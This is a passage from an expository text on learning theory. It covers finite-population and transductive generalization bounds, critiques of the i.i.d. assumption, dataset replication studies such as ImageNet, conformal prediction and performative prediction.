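We can also derive the i.i.d. theorem from the finite one. Suppose we draw n + k papayas independently from a distribution and use the first n for training. Whichever papayas turn up, all orders of them are equally likely, so the finite theorem limits the probability of a bad draw for every possible stock, and therefore on average. As k grows, any given rule's error on the remaining papayas approaches its true error by the law of large numbers, and the bound doesn't change because it doesn't contain k. Current proofs for i.i.d. data still fix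 the examples and treat only their order as random. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026), for example, does this and applies a Chernoff bound for draws without replacement.

### Counting without a second sample

If k = n, the papayas left on the stall already serve as the second sample, so the counting step alone limits the share of bad draws to 3·Π(2n)·exp(−ε²n). For d = 3 and ε = δ = 0.05, this bound requires about 13,300 papayas, while the theorem requires about 62,000. As in the 1971 proof, the second-sample step makes the theorem's exponent four times smaller.

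The smaller number does not depend on the population being finite. With the same limit on the growth function, Vapnik's later i.i.d. bound requires about 13,500 examples because it avoids the same loss in a different way.

The count is even simpler if the chosen rule makes no training mistakes. Suppose a rule mislabels m of the 2n papayas. It makes no training mistakes only if all m stay on the stall. The first stays in half of the draws, and each further one stays in less than half of the draws in which the earlier ones stayed, so all m stay in at most a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of the draws. If the error on the remaining papayas is above 5%, m is greater than n/20. Multiplying 2⁻ᵐ by the Sauer–Shelah limit on Π(2n) for d = 3 shows that 640 drawn papayas are enough when another 640 remain. For i.i.d. data, the simplified bound of Leboeuf and colleagues required about 1,020 for half-planes.

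Direct counting also works when k and n differ, but then we need an inequality for one rule under draws without replacement. Serfling published one in 1974. If the stock holds N = n + k papayas, the share of draws in which a rule's training error is at least ε above its error on the whole stock is at most

exp(−2nε²/(1 − (n − 1)/N)),

and the same limit holds for a training error that is too low. For an endless supply, the denominator is 1 and this is Hoeffding's inequality. For a small stock, it is a clear improvement. The newcomer needed 738 tastings to test a friend's rule to within five points, but if the stall holds only 1,000 papayas, 425 are enough. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) reports that Serfling thought 1 − n/N would be more natural than 1 − (n − 1)/N, because someone who has tasted the entire stock knows the error rate exactly. That paper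 obtains a slight improvement of this kind when the newcomer draws more than half the stock.

The newcomer cares about the papayas they haven't tasted, however, and the gap to the remaining error is N/k times the gap to the error on the whole stock. With 425 of 1,000 papayas drawn, five points on the whole stock become 8.7 points on the other 575. El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, give an inequality for the remaining error directly. Up to a tiny correction, a single rule's remaining error exceeds its training error by ε or more in at most a share exp(−2ε²nk/(n + k)) of draws. The whole class produces at most Π(n + k) labelings of the stock. So if we keep the constant 3 to cover both directions and the correction, the share of draws in which some rule has a gap above ε is at most

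3·Π(n + k)·exp(−2ε²nk/(n + k)).

The table gives the resulting sample sizes for d = 3 and ε = δ = 0.05. Höltgen and Williamson's theorem requires about 62,000 in every row.

| Papayas left to predict, k | Papayas to draw, n |
|---|---|
| as many as drawn | 13,300 |
| 100,000 | 8,100 |
| 1 million | 8,900 |
| 1 billion | 13,000 |
| 1 trillion | 17,100 |

A larger k makes the remaining error fluctuate less, since it is an average over more papayas. It also gives the class more labelings, which loosens the bound, but only through the logarithm of their number. If only 5,000 papayas remain, this bound can't guarantee a gap of at most five points, however many the newcomer has tasted.

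The second sample removes the bound's dependence on the size of the population by replacing Π(n + k) with Π(2n), but it makes the exponent worse by a factor of up to eight. For d = 3, this gives a better bound only when the stall holds more than about 10⁴⁴ papayas, so direct counting is better for any real population and a class this small.

### Predicting given points

The idea of bounding the error on a particular set of cases is about as old as VC theory. El-Yaniv and Pechyony trace it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book. Vapnik developed it in 1982 and called the task transduction, as opposed to induction, which looks for a general rule. He argued that someone who only wants predictions for particular cases, such as the papayas on one stall, shouldn't first have to solve the harder problem of predicting every possible papaya.

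*Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) describes two versions of the problem. In the first, the full set of inputs is fixed and only the choice of training examples is random, as on the stall. In the second, the training and test examples are all drawn independently from one distribution, and the learner sees the test inputs without their labels. Vapnik proved that a guarantee that holds for every possible fixed set also holds in the second version. The proof averages over the sets, as in the derivation of the i.i.d. theorem above.

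Vapnik's bound for the fixed set uses the hypergeometric distribution to compute the exact share of draws in which a rule has a gap above ε. Vapnik takes the worst case over all possible numbers of mistakes and finds the smallest ε that makes this share small enough for the union bound. The result is tight but has no explicit formula, so a computer has to tabulate it. Derbeko and colleagues derive somewhat looser bounds with explicit formulas.

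They also use an advantage that the i.i.d. theorem doesn't offer. Anyone who can see all the papayas on the stall can use their colors and softness to choose the class of rules, as long as the choice doesn't depend on which papayas are drawn or how they taste. For example, the newcomer can sort the whole stock into ten clusters of similar papayas and consider only rules that give each cluster a single label, which leaves 1,024 possible labelings. With k = n and ε = δ = 0.05, about 4,400 tastings are enough, compared with 13,300 for a class of dimension 3. But the gap doesn't show whether papayas in the same cluster taste alike. If they don't, even the best of these rules has a high error, and the newcomer will see this in the training error.

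El-Yaniv and Pechyony replace the count of labelings with a version of Rademacher complexity for a fixed stock. They randomly assign each papaya +1 with probability nk/(n + k)², −1 with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. The complexity is 1/n + 1/k times the expected value of the largest sum of these numbers that any rule in the class can get over its mistakes. The resulting bound is explicit, and it can be small for a class with many similar rules. The constants are large, though. When k = n, one of the terms that doesn't depend on the class is about 10/√n, which alone exceeds five percentage points until n reaches about 41,000.

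Algorithmic stability also has a finite-population version. In *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009) consider swapping one training example with one of the remaining examples. If no such swap changes the squared error on any example by more than β, then the gap between the training error and the error on the remaining examples, averaged over all draws, is at most β. They found that several widely used transductive methods are not stable in general.

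Sharper results require bounding the worst case over the class as a single random quantity, rather than adding up failures rule by rule. Talagrand's inequality and its refinements do this for independent draws. *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (2014) reported that no inequality of this type was known for draws without replacement, and supplied one. But the resulting error bounds contained the factors N/n and N/k, so they could grow instead of shrinking when one part of the stock was much smaller than the other.

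*Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (Yang, 2023) removed these factors, leaving only an extra logarithm in the term for the failure probability. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) removed that logarithm too. The newer proof tracks how the largest gap changes as a drawn papaya is repeatedly swapped with an undrawn one. For a class with a perfect rule and k ≥ n ≥ d, it gives ERM a remaining error of order d·ln(en/d)/n. An earlier bound had the population size N inside the logarithm, as direct counting does. The new bound therefore doesn't grow with the population, and it matches the standard rate for ERM on i.i.d. data. Yang adds that a suitable randomized method can remove the remaining logarithm and reach order d/n.

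### The dimension remains

None of these results removes the factor d, and for guarantees that cover every possible labeling, no proof could. The random-label argument for i.i.d. data carries over. Suppose k = n, the class shatters d kinds of papaya, and nearly all the papayas on the stall are of one tasty kind. There is one papaya of each of the other d − 1 kinds, and coin tosses decide their tastes. On average, half of these papayas remain undrawn, and any method mislabels half of those, because seeing their color and softness doesn't reveal how the coins landed. The expected remaining error is therefore at least

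(d − 1)/(4n).

Yang cites a published lower bound of the same form, (d − 1)/(16n), for n of at least 9. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) finds such limits almost identical to those for i.i.d. data and concludes that transduction is in general as hard as induction. Seeing the test inputs can help on a particular problem, as the clusters show, but it doesn't help in the worst case.

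If a class shatters the entire stock, the guaranteed error is higher than the 1/4 in the i.i.d. no-free-lunch argument. The error there was lower because the newcomer could meet a kind of papaya they had already tasted. When all the papayas on the stall are different, no remaining papaya matches a drawn one, so if coin tosses decide the tastes, every method has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the remaining papayas.

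The image network with one hidden layer can shatter at least 399,840 inputs in general position, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, including the test set. If those images are in general position, then for every choice of 50,000 training images, some setting of the parameters labels all of them correctly as animals or vehicles and gets the other 10,000 wrong. The largest gap in the class between training error and error on the remaining images is therefore 100 percentage points in every draw, so no bound on the largest gap can be informative. The direct count gives a bound of 158 points.

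Höltgen and Williamson's theorem uses the limit 1.5·(2n)ᵈ/d! on the growth function, which holds only if 2n is greater than d. The theorem doesn't state this condition. With n = k = 50,000 and d = 399,840, the formula gives a share of bad draws below 10⁻⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰, although every draw may be bad. For such a class we have to use Π(2n) = 2²ⁿ instead. The theorem then limits the gap to 235 percentage points, and direct counting limits it to 118.

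Counting the bits that store a model doesn't give a tighter bound for a finite population either. Suppose the 15.1 trillion training tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model were a random half of a stock twice that size. Counting the model's 16-bit settings would then limit the gap between the error rates on the two halves to 53 percentage points. The limit was 37 points in the i.i.d. calculation, which compared the training error with a fixed true error. The finite-population limit is looser because the error rate on the other half also varies from draw to draw.

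## What is gained by dropping the data-generating distribution, and what stays unexplained?

The finite-population theorem removes the distribution from the mathematics but keeps the factor d, so it doesn't help explain why large networks predict well. Höltgen and Williamson value it because, they argue, data about people have no true distribution and learning theory doesn't need one.

### The case against a true distribution

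The "true distribution" can be defined as the frequencies in some population, such as everyone living in the US over a certain period. The probability that a person with given attributes will default on a loan is then the share of such people who do.

This share depends on the period. If few people have exactly these attributes, counting over 20 years instead of 10 can change it a lot. It also depends on which attributes define the group. A woman's risk of lung cancer is one number among women her age and another among those who smoke. With enough attributes, she is the only member of her group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

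A real lender also never has to predict the same loan twice, whereas standard theory treats people as draws with replacement, so the same cases can appear in both the training data and the future. Suppose that among millions of people only three share a very favorable profile, including a high income, and two of them default. The "true" probability of default for this profile is 2/3, but it would be foolish to refuse the third person a loan for that reason. The lender does better to rely on the general pattern that high earners rarely default.

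We could instead think of the distribution as something abstract that produces the frequencies. Höltgen and Williamson compare this to the "average man" of Adolphe Quetelet, a 19th-century statistician who wanted to explain why crime rates barely changed from year to year. Their theorem describes such stability without assuming a hidden cause, by showing that most ways of dividing a long list of cases in half give two halves with similar rates.

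They make an exception for games of chance, where the odds hardly change when we learn more about the dice or the wheel. They also concede that many languages may be stable enough for the usual assumption to be harmless, which could exclude much of language modelling from their argument.

### Predicting incomes from census data

To show how much the choice of population matters, Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict incomes in the four largest US states. One model in each pair was trained on records from 2017, and the other on the same records plus those from 2014–2016. With well-tuned boosted decision trees, the two models' predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10% for about 10% of people, though their accuracy was nearly the same.

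The choice of years therefore matters to individuals even when it doesn't matter on average. But this experiment doesn't refute the idea of a true distribution. Two models trained on different amounts of data from one fixed distribution would both be imperfect estimates, so they would also give different predictions for some people. In the experiment, the differences were larger for finer models and smaller states, as we'd also expect from estimation error.

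In a second experiment, models trained on 2014 data lost accuracy with each later year, as other researchers had found for the US as a whole. Estimation error alone would not produce a steady decline. A distribution that changes over time could still explain it, but then the theorem for i.i.d. data no longer covers the later years.

### A harmless idealization?

Learning theorists can perhaps calculate with distributions that don't exist, as physicists do with frictionless planes. A set of 2026 *Lecture notes* on neural networks calls the i.i.d. assumption reasonable because it amounts to working with a clean data set. In a collection of cat and dog pictures, a picture of a toad violates "identically distributed" and a duplicate violates "independent", so a careful researcher removes both. Cleaning the training data this way is sound practice, but it doesn't make next year's pictures resemble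 this year's.

Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls that Leibniz objected in letters to Bernoulli that causes in the world don't stay constant. Vovk has no doubt that the i.i.d. assumption is very limited, but he is uncertain whether it is still a good place to start, which it might be if more realistic cases reduce to it.

Höltgen and Williamson reply that the idealization does harm when the data are about people. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying that it followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If real chances exist, a low average error suggests that the model is close to them, and its designers' choices seem to need no further defense. Yet models with nearly the same average error often give predictions for the same person that differ by 20 to 40 percentage points.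 The idealization can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. In theory, any departure from the true probabilities reduces accuracy. But in experiments on three large data sets, leaving out a protected attribute such as gender reduced the difference in outcomes between groups by 15% to 80%, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

These are good reasons not to describe a prediction as someone's true risk, but weaker reasons against the 1971 theorem. The theorem limits the gap between two average error rates and doesn't require the learner to estimate anyone's probability. A researcher can use a distribution to calculate a sample size without believing that each job seeker has a true risk.

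### When are all draws equally likely?

The newcomer can apply the finite-population theorem to their own draw only if all draws were equally likely, which Höltgen and Williamson call "an additional assumption". On the stall with six papayas, the three firmest were one of the two worst draws. If the seller keeps the firmest at the front, a newcomer who takes the front three gets this bad draw every time.

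Small departures from equal chances do little harm. If no draw is more than c times as likely as under equal chances, the probability of a bad draw is at most c times the share of bad draws. For a class of dimension 3 and ε = δ = 0.05, with as many papayas left as drawn, direct counting required 13,300 papayas. Allowing c = 1,000 raises this only to about 16,300. But if the newcomer always takes the same n of 2n papayas, c is the number of possible draws, which grows almost like 4ⁿ, too fast for any sample size to compensate.

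One advantage of a finite population is that it can be sampled at random. If the newcomer picks papayas with a random number generator, the equal chances come from the method of picking, whatever produced the papayas. A polling organization that draws names from a register does the same. But nobody can draw at random from papayas that haven't grown yet. In most applications, the training data are past cases and the remaining data are future ones, so timing determines which cases are in the training data.

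*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) similarly argues that PAC learning is circular. No finite record implies an assumption about all data, so the i.i.d. assumption has to be taken as an axiom. But PAC learning's guarantee is conditional on that assumption, so it isn't circular, though it leaves Hume's objection unanswered. The same is true of a guarantee that assumes equal chances when some of the cases lie in the future.

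### Samples that nobody drew at random

For such cases, Höltgen and Williamson recommend methods from survey statistics, and cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's work on what he calls the data defect correlation. We can see why this correlation matters by applying it to a single rule. Give each papaya on the stall one number that is 1 if the newcomer draws it and 0 if not, and another that is 1 if the rule mislabels it and 0 if not. Let ρ be the correlation between these two numbers over the whole stall, f the fraction of papayas drawn, and u the rule's error on all of them. Then

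remaining error − training error = −ρ·√(u(1 − u)) / √(f(1 − f)).

This is an identity, so it holds for every draw, random or not. The covariance of the two numbers is f times the difference between the training error and u. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and √(u(1 − u)), gives ρ. The formula then follows because u is the average of the training error and the remaining error, weighted by f and 1 − f.

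Suppose a stall holds a million papayas, the newcomer draws half of them, and a rule mislabels 10% of the total. In a random draw, the correlation ρ between being drawn and being mislabeled is typically about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, in size, so the error rates on the drawn and remaining papayas differ by about 0.06 percentage points. If the newcomer instead tends to avoid bruised papayas, which the rule often gets wrong, ρ might be −0.05. That correlation is barely noticeable, but it makes the training error 8.5% and the error on the remaining papayas 11.5%. The training error is then 1.5 points below the error on the whole stall, which is about as far off as it would typically be with a random draw of only 400 papayas.

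A larger sample doesn't fix this, because ρ shrinks only if the way of choosing improves. The newcomer can't calculate ρ from the papayas they drew, since it depends on mistakes they haven't seen. They have to know something about how the sample was chosen.

### Collecting ImageNet again

Researchers usually can't check whether a sample matches its intended population. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues came close in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested existing models on the new sets. For ImageNet, they used pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and hired workers on the same online platform.

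Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error with 10,000 new pictures is about one point.

Another possible cause was reuse of the old test sets, since researchers had tuned models on them for years. If later models had mainly adapted to the old pictures, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could still have lowered every model's accuracy on new pictures by about the same amount.

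Recht and colleagues found a better explanation in how people select pictures. Workers saw a grid of candidate pictures and marked those that showed, say, a goldfish. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who mark it. The researchers made three test sets from the same candidates, each with a different requirement for selection frequency.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
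|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All the pictures were correctly labelled, but accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on which ones were chosen. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed since AlexNet.

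The first row still looks puzzling, because the original ImageNet pictures had an average frequency of 71%, slightly below that of the matched set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise. With about ten workers per picture, some doubtful pictures get high frequencies by luck. The Flickr candidates included more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, which people had already filtered. A candidate with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same measurement to be a doubtful picture that had scored high by luck. If new workers judged such pictures, their average frequency would probably fall, just as the fair coins that came up heads ten times in a row would probably show fewer heads if flipped ten more times.

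Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the new pictures were harder. Skilled researchers had tried to draw them from the same population, so "the ImageNet distribution" is not specific enough to predict accuracy to within ten points.

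The ranking of models was much more stable than their accuracy. *ImageNot* (2024) tested this with a data set that had the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but was otherwise as different as possible. A program chose the pictures from a noisy web crawl using only their captions. When researchers trained well-known networks from scratch on this data set, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions changed language models' scores but largely preserved their order.

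Selection can also change rankings. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) compared how models rank on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, and on the MMLU questions left after the makers of a harder version filtered them with the help of eight models. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order on the remaining questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets. Most of the reversals were between models that scored close to chance, and some may have occurred because the remaining questions were harder.

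VC theory doesn't predict that rankings will survive a change of data. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would. Suppose every picture has a difficulty, each model j has a skill s_j, and the model is right with probability Φ(s_j − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

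Φ( (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every model's accuracy but keeps the models in the same order, because a single scale of difficulty applies to all of them. Recht and colleagues present this account only as an illustration, and nobody has shown why images and networks should behave this way.

### Bounds without probability

If we can't assume that new data come from the old distribution, we can try to measure how different they are. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, look for bounds of the form

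error on new data ≤ error on training data + dissimilarity of the two data sets.

Such a bound contains no probability and holds for any two data sets. One of their theorems, which goes back to work from 1959, concerns the minimum-norm interpolant from the discussion of double descent, which predicts a papaya's sweetness as w·x. Call its weight vector w_in, and let w_all be the shortest vector that fits both the training papayas and the new ones. Then

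average squared error on the new papayas ≤ D²·(‖w_all‖² − ‖w_in‖²).

D² measures how much the training papayas leave undetermined about the new ones. It is the largest average squared prediction on the new papayas that any weight vector of length 1 can make while predicting exactly zero for every training papaya. For a single new papaya, D is the distance from its measurements to the nearest weighted sum of the training papayas' measurements.

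The proof uses the difference w_all − w_in. Both vectors fit the training papayas, so the difference predicts zero for all of them. On the new papayas, w_all is exactly right, so the difference gives the errors of w_in. By the definition of D, the average square of these errors is at most D² times the squared length of the difference. Because w_in is the shortest vector that fits the training data, it is perpendicular to the difference, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared length is ‖w_all‖² − ‖w_in‖².

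Suppose the only training papaya has measurements (1, 0) and sweetness 2, so w_in is (2, 0). A new papaya has measurements (0.8, 0.6) and sweetness 1.9. The prediction is 1.6, so the squared error is 0.09. The shortest vector that fits both papayas is (2, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.25 more than that of w_in. The new papaya lies a distance of 0.6 from the line through the training papaya, so D² is 0.36. The bound is therefore 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, which equals the squared error, as it always does when there is only one new papaya.

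The newcomer can calculate D² as soon as they see the new papayas, but they can't calculate ‖w_all‖ without tasting them. To get a guarantee before tasting, they need a further assumption, such as that some weight vector of length at most B fits all the papayas, past and future. The bound then becomes D²·(B² − ‖w_in‖²). This assumption replaces the assumption of a data-generating distribution, and the newcomer can later check it against the papayas they taste.

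We can also add the i.i.d. assumption at the end of the argument. Let w_m be the shortest vector that fits m papayas, and suppose every papaya's measurement vector has length at most R. Then D² is at most R², so the expected squared error on the next papaya is at most R² times the expected increase in ‖w_m‖² when that papaya joins the training data. If we add up these bounds from m = 1 to m = n, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is at most R²B². The expected error is therefore at most R²B²/n at some sample size up to n.

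For rules with two labels, Raginsky and Recht prove a similar bound for support vector machines with boundaries through the origin. Suppose a boundary separates n papayas with margin Δ. We leave out each papaya in turn, retrain on the others, and test the result on the one we left out. At most R²/Δ² of the n tests can fail, wherever the papayas came from. If Δ is one tenth of R and n is 10,000, at most 1% of the tests can fail. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the result in 1974 for i.i.d. data, but the leave-one-out argument doesn't need that assumption. We need it only to conclude that the next papaya will be like one we left out.

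This approach doesn't replace every probabilistic proof. Raginsky and Recht note that PAC-Bayes bounds, and uniform convergence bounds that rely on Rademacher complexity, have no similarly straightforward deterministic version.

### Regret in online learning

In online learning, the newcomer predicts how each papaya will taste before trying it, then tastes it and may change their prediction rule. Their regret is their average error over the whole sequence minus the average error of the best single rule in the class, chosen with hindsight. Theorems about regret make no assumption about where the papayas come from, and many hold even if an opponent picks them.

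The perceptron's limit of 1/γ² mistakes is a guarantee of this kind, because it holds whatever order the papayas arrive in. It covers future papayas only if the boundary that separated the earlier ones with margin γ still separates them. A regret bound likewise guarantees good predictions only if some rule in the class does well on the whole sequence, because the newcomer can have no regret and still be wrong half the time if every rule does badly.

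Without any assumption about order, a finite VC dimension isn't enough to guarantee accurate prediction. Suppose an opponent first offers a papaya of medium softness and decides its taste by a coin toss. Each later papaya has a softness halfway between the softest "not tasty" papaya so far and the firmest "tasty" one, and another toss decides its taste. Softness thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1, and some threshold always fits the whole sequence, but every prediction method is wrong half the time on average. The i.i.d. assumption rules out this opponent because it requires each papaya to be independent of the earlier ones.

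If the papayas are i.i.d., online-to-batch conversion turns a bound on regret into a bound on the expected error on new data. This works because each prediction is then a fair test of a rule learned from the earlier papayas.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of a single one. Suppose the newcomer has a formula for sweetness, found by any method, and records the size of its error on each of 19 papayas that played no part in finding it. If the 20th papaya's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, the chance that it is the largest is at most 1/20. So the newcomer can predict that the 20th papaya's sweetness differs from the formula's answer by no more than the largest of the 19 errors, and be right with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however complex the formula is, although a bad formula gives a wide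 range.

The argument requires that all orders of the 20 papayas are equally likely, a property called exchangeability. I.i.d. data have this property, and so do papayas drawn at random from a stall without replacement. According to Vovk, the difference between exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption disappears for infinite sequences, because Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones. Such a sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew all the data from it.

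A finite sequence can be exchangeable without being a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. If a stall holds one tasty papaya and one that isn't, and the newcomer takes both in random order, the two never taste the same. In any mixture of i.i.d. sequences, two papayas taste the same at least half the time. But Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Alexander Gammerman showed that assuming i.i.d. data allows only a limited improvement on conformal prediction, which assumes only exchangeability.

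Exchangeability still excludes change over time. If papayas get sweeter through the season, the last one is more likely than the others to have the largest error. Höltgen and Williamson therefore think conformal prediction is open to much the same criticism as the i.i.d. assumption.

### Predictions that change the population

All these accounts treat future cases as unaffected by predictions, but people can react to a prediction. A navigation app that warns of a traffic jam may lead drivers to take other routes, so that the jam never forms. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues extend the classical bounds to such cases in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026).

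When a model's predictions change the data it is later retrained on, its error can still be bounded relative to the best possible error. The bound holds if the first sample is i.i.d., neither the data nor the model can shift the next round of data by more than a limited amount, and the loss function meets certain restrictions. If at most m of the n people in the sample change in response to predictions in any round, the bound on the excess error has three parts. Two come from ordinary sampling error and shrink as n grows. The third grows with m/n, so it disappears only if the share of people who react goes to zero. Repeated retraining can make this third part grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

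An employment office might use predictions to decide who gets job training. If the training works, people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment find jobs, and the data no longer show what would have happened to them without it. The more people the office helps, the weaker the guarantee that its predictions will be accurate for new clients. In the worst case, the model is right about everyone in the sample and wrong about everyone else, so the office can't discover the errors by checking the sample.

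Rodemann and colleagues apply the bound to German labor market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their data within 14 days. If these changes were reactions to predictions, the model's average log loss on the original population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30, with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this and the reactions for 0.29, although the data changed for just 3% of the people. For comparison, predicting 50% for every case gives a log loss of 0.69. The example only illustrates the bound and can't test it, because the records don't show which changes a prediction caused.

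The theory uses the share of people who react in the sample to estimate the share who will react in the rest of the population. This is reasonable if the office first tries the model on a random sample of job seekers from the whole country. If it tries the model only in Bavaria, the estimate also depends on people in Hamburg reacting as Bavarians do, and the Bavarian data can't show whether they will.
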